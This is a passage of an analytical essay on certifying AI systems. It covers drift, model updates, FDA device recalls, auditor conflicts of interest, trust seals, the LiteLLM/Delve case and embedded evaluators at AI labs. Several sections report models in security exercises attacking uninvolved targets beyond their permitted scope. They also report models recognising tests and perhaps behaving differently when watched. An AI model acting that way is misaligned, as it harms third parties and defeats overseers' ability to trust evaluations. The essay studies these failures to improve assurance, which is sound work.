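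Attackers choose their inputs deliberately. If one phrase in ten million gets abuse past the filter, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Assessors can also search for such weaknesses. In an illustration by Kaur, a team of testers would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt by this team provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary benchmark prompts that reveal no fault, when testing for a fault that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. But if the team would also break 90% of safe models, its failure would not help distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. A certificate based on attempted attacks should therefore report how the same team fared against models already known to be weak or strong.

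### Changed surroundings

The filter can perform worse after the assessor tests it, even if the filter itself hasn't changed. Applicants may pick up new slang, the employer may start hiring abroad, or applicants may learn which phrases help them get past the filter. Like the runway detector in fog, the filter fails more often when the inputs it handles badly become more common.

Recalls of medical devices give some idea of how much the circumstances of use matter. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices that the US FDA had authorised by August 2024. They matched the devices with American adverse-event reports and with safety notices from 18 European countries. For 31 devices, the reports described a usage problem, such as staff not using the software as the manufacturer expected. Manufacturers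 recalled 12 of those 31 (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (3.6%).

After adjustment for other characteristics, devices with usage problems had about 3.3 times the risk of recall. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.97 to 10.7, because there were few recalls. The comparison is also partly circular, since the same incident can lead to both a report of a usage problem and a recall. Some hospitals may have departed from the instructions from the first day, so the result is better evidence that conditions of use matter than that they change over time.

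### Changed models

After a test, a supplier can update the model, an integrator can fine-tune it, and either can rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to a new tool. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) shows how much behaviour can change between releases. The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 100 simulated security exercises, each with a permitted target, and counted how often a model tried to attack somebody else. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

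A certificate for GPT-5.5 on this property would have been a poor guide to either of the later OpenAI models. Those models are new releases rather than patches, but an integrator whose software always calls the supplier's latest model still gets them.

Fine-tuning can undo a safeguard that an assessor has verified. In October 2026, AISI reported on freely available protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. It found that the safeguard was effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". An assessor could correctly certify that such a model lacks a dangerous ability, and a customer could then restore that ability by fine-tuning the model.

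However, test results can change even when the model does not. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, 20 times on each prompt, varying only the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how much the answers vary. A single run agreed with the majority verdict for 92.5% of prompts, and using three runs raised the figure to 95%. If every answer is either safe or unsafe, two single runs of this unchanged model would disagree on roughly 7% to 14% of prompts. An assessor who compares one run before an update with one run after it could mistake this random variation for a change in the model, or miss a real change that the variation hides. Reassessment therefore needs several runs per prompt, which multiplies its cost.

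### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) examines an episode in July 2026 in which models in a security evaluation took unsanctioned actions against real, uninvolved people. No harm resulted. The 100 exercises are part of the same investigation, and Järviniemi and colleagues read the models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test.

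Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two suspicions that skew a test in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may act more recklessly than it would in a real setting, so the test overstates the danger, while a model that thinks it is being checked may act more carefully, so the test understates the danger. Anthropic's later models behaved better in the exercises than Mythos 5, but they also recognised the purpose of the exercises more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say with confidence that the models have become safer. They add that written reasoning is hard to verify.

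More trials do not solve this problem. If a model recognises all 3,000 trials as tests, the bound of 0.1% applies to its behaviour in tests, and three million trials would only measure that behaviour more precisely. Kaur also notes that if a model settles on one way of behaving once it suspects a test, the trials are not independent, and thousands of them give an assessor something closer to one observation. This can happen without the supplier arranging it.

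Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model said it was in a simulation, partly because some models also say this in real use. A certifier who follows this advice can still refuse a certificate because of bad behaviour in a test. Granting one is harder, because if the model recognised the test, the certifier also needs records of ordinary use to support a clean result.

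### AI medical devices after authorisation

The FDA has been authorising AI devices since 1995, so these devices provide the longest field record of what happens after an outside body accepts an AI product for a stated use. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, most go through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. That earlier device may itself have reached the market by comparison with another, so a gap in the evidence can carry over from one device to the next many times.

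*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%). Of these recalls, 109 were for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the 182 recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices.

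The study estimates that manufacturers recall 3.4% of devices in the first year, about 1.6% a year over the next two and less than 1% a year after that. This falling rate suggests that many of the faults were there at clearance and that ordinary use exposed them, because the rate should rise as devices age if decay causes most recalls. The data are not conclusive, because the study leaves out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, and manufacturers may use those updates to deal with drift.

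Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren and colleagues found a similar gap in the raw figures, with manufacturers recalling 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But the gap shrinks after adjusting for other characteristics. For a typical device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. Whether the software came with hardware mattered more, since manufacturers recalled 12.1% of combined products and 2.1% of standalone programs.

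The two studies cover largely the same devices, so they are not independent confirmations. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* counted 13 recalled devices that had reported a clinical study, so having a study does not guarantee that a device will avoid recall. Only four of the 13 gave details of the study's design. A careful manufacturer may also recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale. The record supports testing in realistic use before certification and checking again within months rather than years.

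### Updates approved in advance

A manufacturer that improves a cleared device may need a new clearance, which discourages improvements. Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA approve certain future changes along with the device. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the expected benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without applying again. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new application.

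For example, the maker of software that finds nodules in lung scans might plan to retrain it for new scanner models. The plan could require the retrained version to find at least 90% of the nodules in a reserved set of scans, with no more false alarms than before. An update that meets both conditions can go to hospitals immediately. If the maker also wants the software to diagnose pneumonia, it has to go back to the FDA.

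A certification body could offer the supplier of the hiring filter the same arrangement. The supplier could then add new slurs under the plan, but new languages would need a fresh assessment. The supplier would have to do more work at the start, foreseeing its changes and designing tests for them. This is feasible for a filter with one job but much less so for a general-purpose language model, because retraining it for one purpose can change behaviour that nobody thought to list.

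A fixed test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If an inadequate update has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the supplier submits 20 such updates, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The assessor can limit the number of attempts or supply fresh test data, at further expense. Neither recall study compared devices with and without such plans, so the studies do not show whether plans make updates safer.

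### Expiry and reassessment

The simplest remedy is an expiry date. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. AI certificates now typically last three years or more, which is long for a model that its supplier replaces every few months. Renewing the hypothetical $500,000 assessment of a language model every year would cost $1.5 million over three years, or $2,500 a year for each of 200 customers. Even with annual renewal, a model that changed the day after its assessment would still have a valid certificate for up to a year.

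A scheme can instead require reassessment after an important change. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) call for reassessment both at planned intervals and after triggers such as retraining, a new deployment setting, a failure or a newly discovered attack. They drew 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 published studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them in July and August 2026. About 84% agreed with repeated or triggered reassessment. One practitioner warned against "over-burdening low risk systems", and others wanted the effort to depend on the risk.

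The ratings only weakly support any particular requirement. At least 71% of respondents agreed with each item on the list, so the survey does little to help a scheme owner who has the resources for only some of them choose which to include. More than half of the respondents were between 18 and 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness. Nobody has yet tried the list in a real audit.

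Its 44th requirement is the most relevant to components. Comments from two respondents prompted it, and nobody rated it. Under this requirement, auditors should list the outside models, data and services that a system depends on, work out how a change in each could affect the system, and state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion. An integrator could use that list to decide which suppliers must announce their updates. Triggers depend on these announcements because customers cannot respond to changes they don't know about.

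### Binding a certificate to one version

A cryptographic hash lets customers detect some changes themselves. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single number in the file produces a different string. Finding a second file with the same string is practically impossible. If the certificate for the filter includes the hash of the tested file, the integrator can compare it with the hash of its own copy. The check takes very little computation and can run every time the tool starts.

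Comparing hashes works only for customers who have the model file. When a supplier runs the model on its own servers, the integrator sees only the answers and must trust the supplier about which version produced them. The hash also doesn't cover the standing instructions, temperature setting or connected tools unless the certifier includes them. And a matching hash cannot show that the inputs still resemble those in the test.

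A mismatch is hard to interpret, because the string changes just as completely for a corrected typing error as for a retrained model. Strict binding can also delay repairs. If the supplier fixes a dangerous flaw, the repaired filter has no certificate until somebody assesses it, and until then the integrator must choose between the flawed certified version and the repaired uncertified one.

### Continuous monitoring

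Under continuous certification, a certificate stays valid only while regular measurements remain within stated limits. Owotogbe and colleagues describe the monitoring this needs. The operator decides what to measure, how often, and which results should lead to an investigation, and somebody checks each automatic alert before treating it as proof of a decline. Anisetti and colleagues want certification to also steer a model's development so that each new version keeps the certified properties, but they leave the method to future work.

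An increase in rare failures takes a long time to detect. If the hiring tool's rate of serious errors doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the firm needs to check about 9,000 CVs to have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 1,000 CVs a month, that takes nine months, and paying someone to judge whether each decision was right would cost $18,000 at $2 a CV. Waiting to see how hires perform can't replace these checks, because the employer never learns how the people it rejected would have done the job.

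Customers could find the problem much faster by pooling their results. Together, 200 firms of that size would have results for more than 9,000 CVs in under two days. But they would need somewhere to send their reports. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that aviation has mandatory incident reporting and drugs are monitored after they go on sale, while the United States has no standard, compulsory channel for reporting AI failures. The voluntary AI Incident Database lacks the authority and coverage to serve as one. Pooled figures can also hide a local decline. If the tool gets worse only for the one firm that receives CVs in French, the average across 200 firms hardly changes, and that firm will have to find the fault in its own records.

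## Can the certifier be relied on?

A test result is useful to an integrator only if somebody ran the test and reported it honestly. In most certification markets, the supplier chooses the assessor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same assessor next time. An assessor who refuses a certificate may therefore lose a client.

Suppose a certification body expects to earn $200,000 in profit from a supplier's future business and would lose $5 million if the scheme owner caught it passing a bad model. If it cares only about profit, it will pass the model whenever the chance of getting caught is below 4%. Most assessors have a conscience and a reputation to protect, so the practical question is how much the incentive changes what they report.

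### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from pollution audits of factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. In the part of the scheme the experiment covered, each plant hires a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures the plant's pollution and reports to the regulator.

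The scheme already had safeguards. Members of an audit team needed degrees in relevant sciences, and the regulator had to recertify each team every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence. Yet plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, when an honest audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

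The experiment covered 473 plants and changed the rules for a randomly chosen half. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

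Towards the end, the colleges also took measurements at plants under the old rules, where auditors did not expect a check. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. 73% of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules reduced this by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

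Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules, where the client no longer chose and paid the auditor. Because firms that reported falsely under the old rules reported much more honestly under the new ones, the false reports were not just the work of a few dishonest firms that a regulator could have struck off.

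Pollution was also lower at plants under the new rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also account for much of the effect. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about honest reporting than about pollution.

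The changes came as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests this pay helped. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher fees would have achieved much without the repeat measurements, since auditors could have kept the extra money and changed nothing. They estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but describe both figures as tentative. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* credits the regulator's involvement from the start with helping the findings influence policy.

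### The same rules for AI assessors

The owner of an AI certification scheme could copy most of this by collecting a flat fee from each supplier, drawing an assessor from a list, and paying a second laboratory to repeat a fifth of the tests without warning. If an assessor falsified five results and each had a 20% chance of being retested, there would be a 67% chance that at least one was retested. For the hypothetical $500,000 assessment of a language model, the repeats would add about $100,000, or $500 for each of 200 customers.

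Repeating a test on a language model is harder than repeating one on a chimney, because a second laboratory would need to run each prompt several times to tell a false report from random variation. Assessors also need time to learn how a supplier's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where this learning is expensive, as in financial auditing, an assessor's assignment should last longer than a year.

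A bigger obstacle is that AI certification is mostly voluntary. The law required Gujarat's plants to have an audit, so they could not escape a strict auditor by going to another scheme. An AI supplier that dislikes random assignment can look for a scheme that lets it choose its own auditor.

### Seals on untrustworthy websites

When suppliers can choose a lenient scheme or none at all, a certificate can be a bad sign. The reason is adverse selection, in which the people most eager to accept an offer are the ones the other side least wants, as when bad drivers buy the most car insurance. Suppose half of 100 safety filters are good. Suppliers submit only ten of the good ones for certification, because the other good filters come from suppliers who already have a strong reputation, but they submit 30 of the weak ones. If the certification body passes all the good applicants and half the weak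 ones, 60% of certified filters are weak (15 of 25), compared with 47% of uncertified filters (35 of 75).

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found this pattern among websites. TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of privacy seals, charged sites up to $7,999 a year and relied largely on what they said about themselves. Edelman compared its member list with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites, signed up for their emails and installed their downloads to look for spam and spyware. Of 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of more than 500,000 sites without one.

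A seal is good news about a site only if

*P*(seal | trustworthy) > *P*(seal | untrustworthy).

In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones did, so a user who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less on seeing the seal. The membership also seems to have become less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 failed the tests, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006 did. Edelman rated the earlier members by their later behaviour, so this trend is less certain than the comparison between sites with and without seals.

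TRUSTe rarely acted against its members. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 led it to require a change. When an early version of Edelman's study appeared, TRUSTe (2006) rejected its conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn a seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without refuting Edelman, since a certifier can reject 12% of its applicants and still attract mostly untrustworthy ones.

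A better defence is that the seal covered privacy, while SiteAdvisor measured spam and unwanted software, which TRUSTe's rules did not restrict. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that users treated the seal as a general sign of good conduct. Some of the gap may therefore exist because users thought the seal covered more than it did.

BBBOnLine, a stricter privacy seal, did better, with only three of its 287 sites failing. Its staff examined applicants in more detail, but this was slow, and the programme later closed to new applicants. The numbers are too small to show that the seal had any value. Among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the seal was associated with lower trustworthiness, though this could be due to chance.

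### LiteLLM and Delve

A more recent case involves LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that many AI products contain. It passes an application's requests to whichever model provider the developer has chosen, so the hiring firm could use it to change language models without rewriting its tool. LiteLLM advertised a SOC 2 report on its security controls and a certificate under ISO 27001, the standard for managing information security. Apostol reports in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that Delve, a start-up that uses AI to prepare companies for such audits, was responsible for both.

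By 19 March 2026, the anonymous writer deepdelver (2026) had accused the start-up Delve, in a piece titled *Delve*, of falsely convincing hundreds of customers that they met the standards. According to *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026), the allegations included fake data and auditors who approved reports without real scrutiny. Delve denied the allegations on 20 March. The technology news site TechInformed reports that Delve replied that it neither conducts audits nor issues fake reports. Delve said that independent licensed auditors issue every final report, and that customers can use their own auditor or one from its network.

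A separate attack had begun on 19 March, when somebody used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy, a program that developers use to scan their software for security flaws. The attackers apparently reached LiteLLM through Trivy, and on 24 March two LiteLLM releases appeared with malware that collected login details from infected computers. On the same day, Delve offered its customers free repeat audits and security tests. About a week later, LiteLLM announced that it would leave Delve, get recertified with help from Delve's competitor Vanta, and find its own auditor. It based that decision on allegations that Delve denied and no court had tested.

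The timing of the malware does not prove that the audits were fake, because a company can pass a genuine audit and still be attacked. To find out whether the audits were real, somebody would have to compare the auditors' working papers with what LiteLLM was doing at the time.

Even if Delve's account is accurate, the arrangement it describes gives auditors an incentive to be lenient. An auditor in Delve's network may depend on Delve for many clients, so a reputation for strictness could cost the auditor far more than one fee. LiteLLM's plan to find its own auditor removes that dependence, but LiteLLM will still choose and pay the auditor.

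A genuine audit might not have prevented the attack either. SOC 2 is supposed to cover a company's policies on the outside software it depends on, so a good auditor might have asked how LiteLLM selected its version of Trivy. This mattered because the attackers had also taken over some of Trivy's tags, which are labels that point to particular versions. A developer who requests a tag gets whatever version the attackers have pointed it to, which can be avoided by requesting a version by its cryptographic hash. But an auditor who checks a sample of controls could easily miss the use of tags, or count the use of a security scanner in LiteLLM's favour.

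Neither the SOC 2 report nor the ISO 27001 certificate covered individual releases. An integrator who had kept to an older version of LiteLLM, identified by its hash, would have avoided the two bad releases whether or not the audits were real.

### A supplier that prepared for the test

A supplier can deceive even an honest assessor. In May 2017 eClinicalWorks, an American company that sells software for patient records, agreed to pay $155 million to settle claims that it had obtained its certification dishonestly. Doctors needed certified software to receive certain government payments.

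To pass the test, the software had to find the standard code for any drug a doctor might prescribe. The US Department of Justice alleged that eClinicalWorks had instead typed the 16 codes used in the test directly into the software, so that it could pass without being able to look up other drugs in the complete database. It also alleged that the software did not reliably record orders for scans or check for dangerous combinations of drugs. The settlement did not determine whether the allegations were true.

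If the supplier knew the test codes in advance, the test was easy to cheat. If the full list had 10,000 codes and the software worked for only 16 of them, testing a single code drawn at random would have had a 99.8% chance of exposing the cheating.

An AI supplier can do something similar by training its model on published test questions, and may do so unintentionally because such questions circulate widely online. This is harder to detect than 16 codes in a program, because nobody can find the memorised answers by reading the model's weights. The assessor needs questions the supplier has never seen, and has to replace them after use if the supplier can record them.

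The eClinicalWorks case began when a software technician who had worked with the program for New York City sued as a whistleblower. A certification body that accepts confidential reports from customers and from suppliers' staff may learn of faults that its own tests miss.

### Accredited bodies and qualified auditors

An accreditation body watches some of a certifier's assessors at work and can withdraw the certifier's accreditation. However, accreditation bodies normally charge the certifiers they oversee, so they can have the same conflict of interest as the certifiers. European Union law limits this by allowing each country only one national accreditation body, which must be non-profit, so certifiers there cannot easily switch to a more lenient one. The body may still lack people who understand machine learning.

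The British government has put more emphasis on the qualifications of individual auditors. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, describes professional certification as a more promising first step than accrediting assurance firms, because the standards for judging those firms are still immature. The government planned to bring together organisations to develop a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills auditors need, and work out what information suppliers should give auditors. It also announced an £11 million fund for new methods of assurance.

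Better qualifications would help, because an auditor who doesn't understand how a model was tested cannot judge whether the test was good. But Gujarat's audit teams already needed degrees and regular recertification, and many of their reports were still false. A code of ethics gives an honest auditor grounds for resisting a client, but the client can still hire a different auditor the next year.

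### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Auditors also need access to the evidence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only the finished model, shortly before release, will miss important risks. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before selling it. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model does not examine. Apollo Research evaluates AI models and wants to do embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Its argument is still sound. In the case of the EUCLEAK patch, for example, Roche could not verify the repair without the source code.

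In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The evaluators do not issue certificates, but the terms they negotiated show what a certifier of the most advanced models could hope to get.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. It also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. The team's six members received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, as Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions. METR took no payment for its first assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, according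 to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

OpenAI chose more evaluators and gave them narrower tasks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own safety training or controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluator to delay publication.

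Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that the access appears much more limited than promised. Four teams using different methods may notice things that one would miss. But a problem outside all four scopes could go unexamined, whereas a team with broad access can investigate anything it finds suspicious.

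A delay can be reasonable if a report describes a flaw that attackers could use before the company repairs it. But a report that arrives two months late may reach the hiring firm after it has built its tool on the model. METR published its report on Anthropic on 5 November, a week after its staff finished their stay.

Redaction can remove important evidence from a published assessment. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR says it could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers risks from AI agents at four companies, says that redactions removed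 nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

Readers know about the missing evidence because METR had secured the right to disclose redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. Apollo Research has a similar right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. A right of this kind should be a minimum requirement for any certificate based on confidential evidence. Without it, an integrator cannot distinguish a complete report from one whose most important evidence has been removed.

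METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic, its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that cared only about pleasing Anthropic would probably have left out the second point.

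*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written before the report came out, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. The published disagreement is some evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR needs Anthropic's permission even though it does not depend on its money. In Gujarat, random assignment took that kind of choice away from the plants.

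Outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence. The chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that Anthropic could not provide the full report, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

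The repeat measurements in Gujarat suggest a way to check such work without publishing trade secrets. A second evaluator, chosen by someone other than Anthropic and bound by the same confidentiality terms, could examine the redacted evidence and report only whether it supports METR's conclusions.

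## What developers, buyers and users do with a certificate

Even an honest and complete certificate can do harm if people rely on it for things the assessor never examined. Supporters of certification expect people to trust a certified component more. Whether that added trust is an improvement depends on which of the component's outputs people then accept.

Suppose a recruiter follows a ranking tool's recommendation for 70 of every 100 applicants, and for 90 after she learns that the tool has a certificate. She cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones, so she follows both at the same rate. If the tool is right about 90 applicants in 100, 18 of the 20 extra recommendations she follows are right and 2 are wrong. If it is right about only 60, 12 are right and 8 are wrong. If each right recommendation she follows counts as a gain of 1 and each wrong one as a loss of 2, the certificate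 leads to a net gain of 14 with the better tool and a net loss of 4 with the weaker one, although it changes her behaviour by the same amount in both cases.

Reliance is well placed when people follow a system's correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. To measure this, researchers have to give people a task with known answers. Most experiments on AI labels instead ask people how much they would trust a system they have only read about.

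### Labels on a hiring tool

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people with no expertise in AI and then surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, matched to the census by age and gender. Each survey participant picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), and rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust each system and how willing they would be to use it. The researchers then introduced the Digital Trust Label, whose 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and asked participants to rate the systems again as if both had the label.

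| Average rating | Without label | With label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, trust | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| High stakes, willingness to use | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Low stakes, trust | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Low stakes, willingness to use | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.6 |

The effects range from 0.27 to 0.51 relative to how much the changes varied from person to person, which the researchers consider small to medium. Willingness to use the hiring system rose much more, from 36 to 64, but only 66 people had chosen that scenario.

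Participants rated each system twice and could easily guess what the researchers were looking for, so some of the increase may be due to politeness. The foundation behind the label contributed CHF 2,500 towards the survey sample but had no part in the research.

The interviews are more worrying. Only two of the 12 interviewees thought the label's definition of "fair user interaction" matched what they had in mind, compared with 11 for security. The fairness criterion requires, for example, that a service not use data to charge some users more than others, but a job applicant could easily think it means that a hiring tool ranks candidates fairly. Some interviewees warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

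In the first experiment in *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 128 people into two groups to avoid repeated ratings. Everyone imagined applying for a job through MyJob, a fictional AI system that decides whom to interview, but only one group saw a certification label. On seven-point scales, that group rated MyJob's competence 0.95 points higher and its concern for their interests 0.84 points higher than the other group did. Their intention to use such systems was 1.10 points higher.

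A second experiment, with 232 people, added a more detailed label that listed the European Union's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The simple label raised the competence rating by 2.06 points and the detailed one by 2.63. It is unclear why the simple label's effect was about twice as large as in the first experiment. Both samples came from social media and were mostly young and living in Germany, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

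All participants read about the same imaginary system. Those who saw the detailed label trusted the system more because of the label's seven headings, though they saw no test results. A supplier could exploit this by choosing a scheme with an impressive list of principles, even if its assessors check very little.

De Almeida and colleagues also tested how a label affects competitors. In their third experiment, 846 people in Britain each rated two AI systems. Those who had first seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less, and were less willing to use it, than people who had seen no label. This reaction helps good suppliers if a missing label indicates poor quality, as it would in the market for lemons. But Scharowski and colleagues point out that buyers cannot tell whether a product without a voluntary label failed the audit or was never audited. A small supplier that could not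 afford certification may therefore lose customers to a labelled competitor whose product is no better.

### A seal that made no difference

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online experiment in which trust seals generally did not affect how much participants trusted an AI system. Trust did increase among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the system, but they also understood these seals least.

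Who issues a label could explain part of the disagreement between the studies. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award a label, 49% of the answers named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. A seal from an institution that people do not know or trust gives them little reason to change their minds.

Another explanation is that a label's effect depends on how much people already trust the system. According to *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025), Wischnewski's team suggested that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and have less effect at either extreme. The Swiss price-comparison scenario fits this, since willingness to use the system started at 75 and rose by only five points. The hiring scenario fits less well, because willingness started fairly low, at 36, and rose much more.

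Some people may also distrust seals in general. *The Contingent Effects of IS Certifications on the Trustworthiness of Websites* (Adam, Lins and colleagues, 2024) tries to reconcile similarly inconsistent results from studies of website certificates. In an online experiment with 757 participants, *Why So Skeptical?* found that consumers who are sceptical about a web seal are more likely to suspect manipulation, trust the provider less and feel less protected. A seal could therefore have an average effect near zero because it reassures some people and puts others off.

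Graded labels might guide trust better than a simple seal, because they can also warn people. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer showed people imaginary products with data security and privacy labels, and found that higher levels on the label increased trust and reduced anxiety. In another experiment, Pfeuffer put traffic-light labels on imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, and better ratings also raised how much people thought a product was worth. People evidently understand such scales, but a green light on a hiring tool would still combine results for security, accuracy and fairness that an employer might want to see separately.

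### After people have used the system

People may rely on a label less after they have seen the system make mistakes. In *Certified But Imperfect*, the company OwnYourAI summarizes a research paper on an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestation. Before they began, those who thought the system was certified rated their trust in it at 3.53 on average, compared with 3.19 among the others. They also reported slightly less vigilance (3.67 compared with 3.87).

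After people had used the system, the certificate no longer directly affected either rating, and the system's reliability mattered most. A certified system that performed badly disappointed people more than an uncertified one did, so their trust fell further.

This is reassuring only for tasks in which people can see how well the system performs. An employer gets no such feedback about the applicants its hiring tool rejects, so its initial trust in a certified tool may last for years.

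The experiment also measured reliance. When a system was unreliable, people followed its correct advice more often if it had a certificate. Well-placed reliance also requires rejecting wrong advice. A recruiter who followed all recommendations more often, right or wrong, like the one in the earlier example, would also follow more correct advice.

### Practitioners and the issuer's credibility

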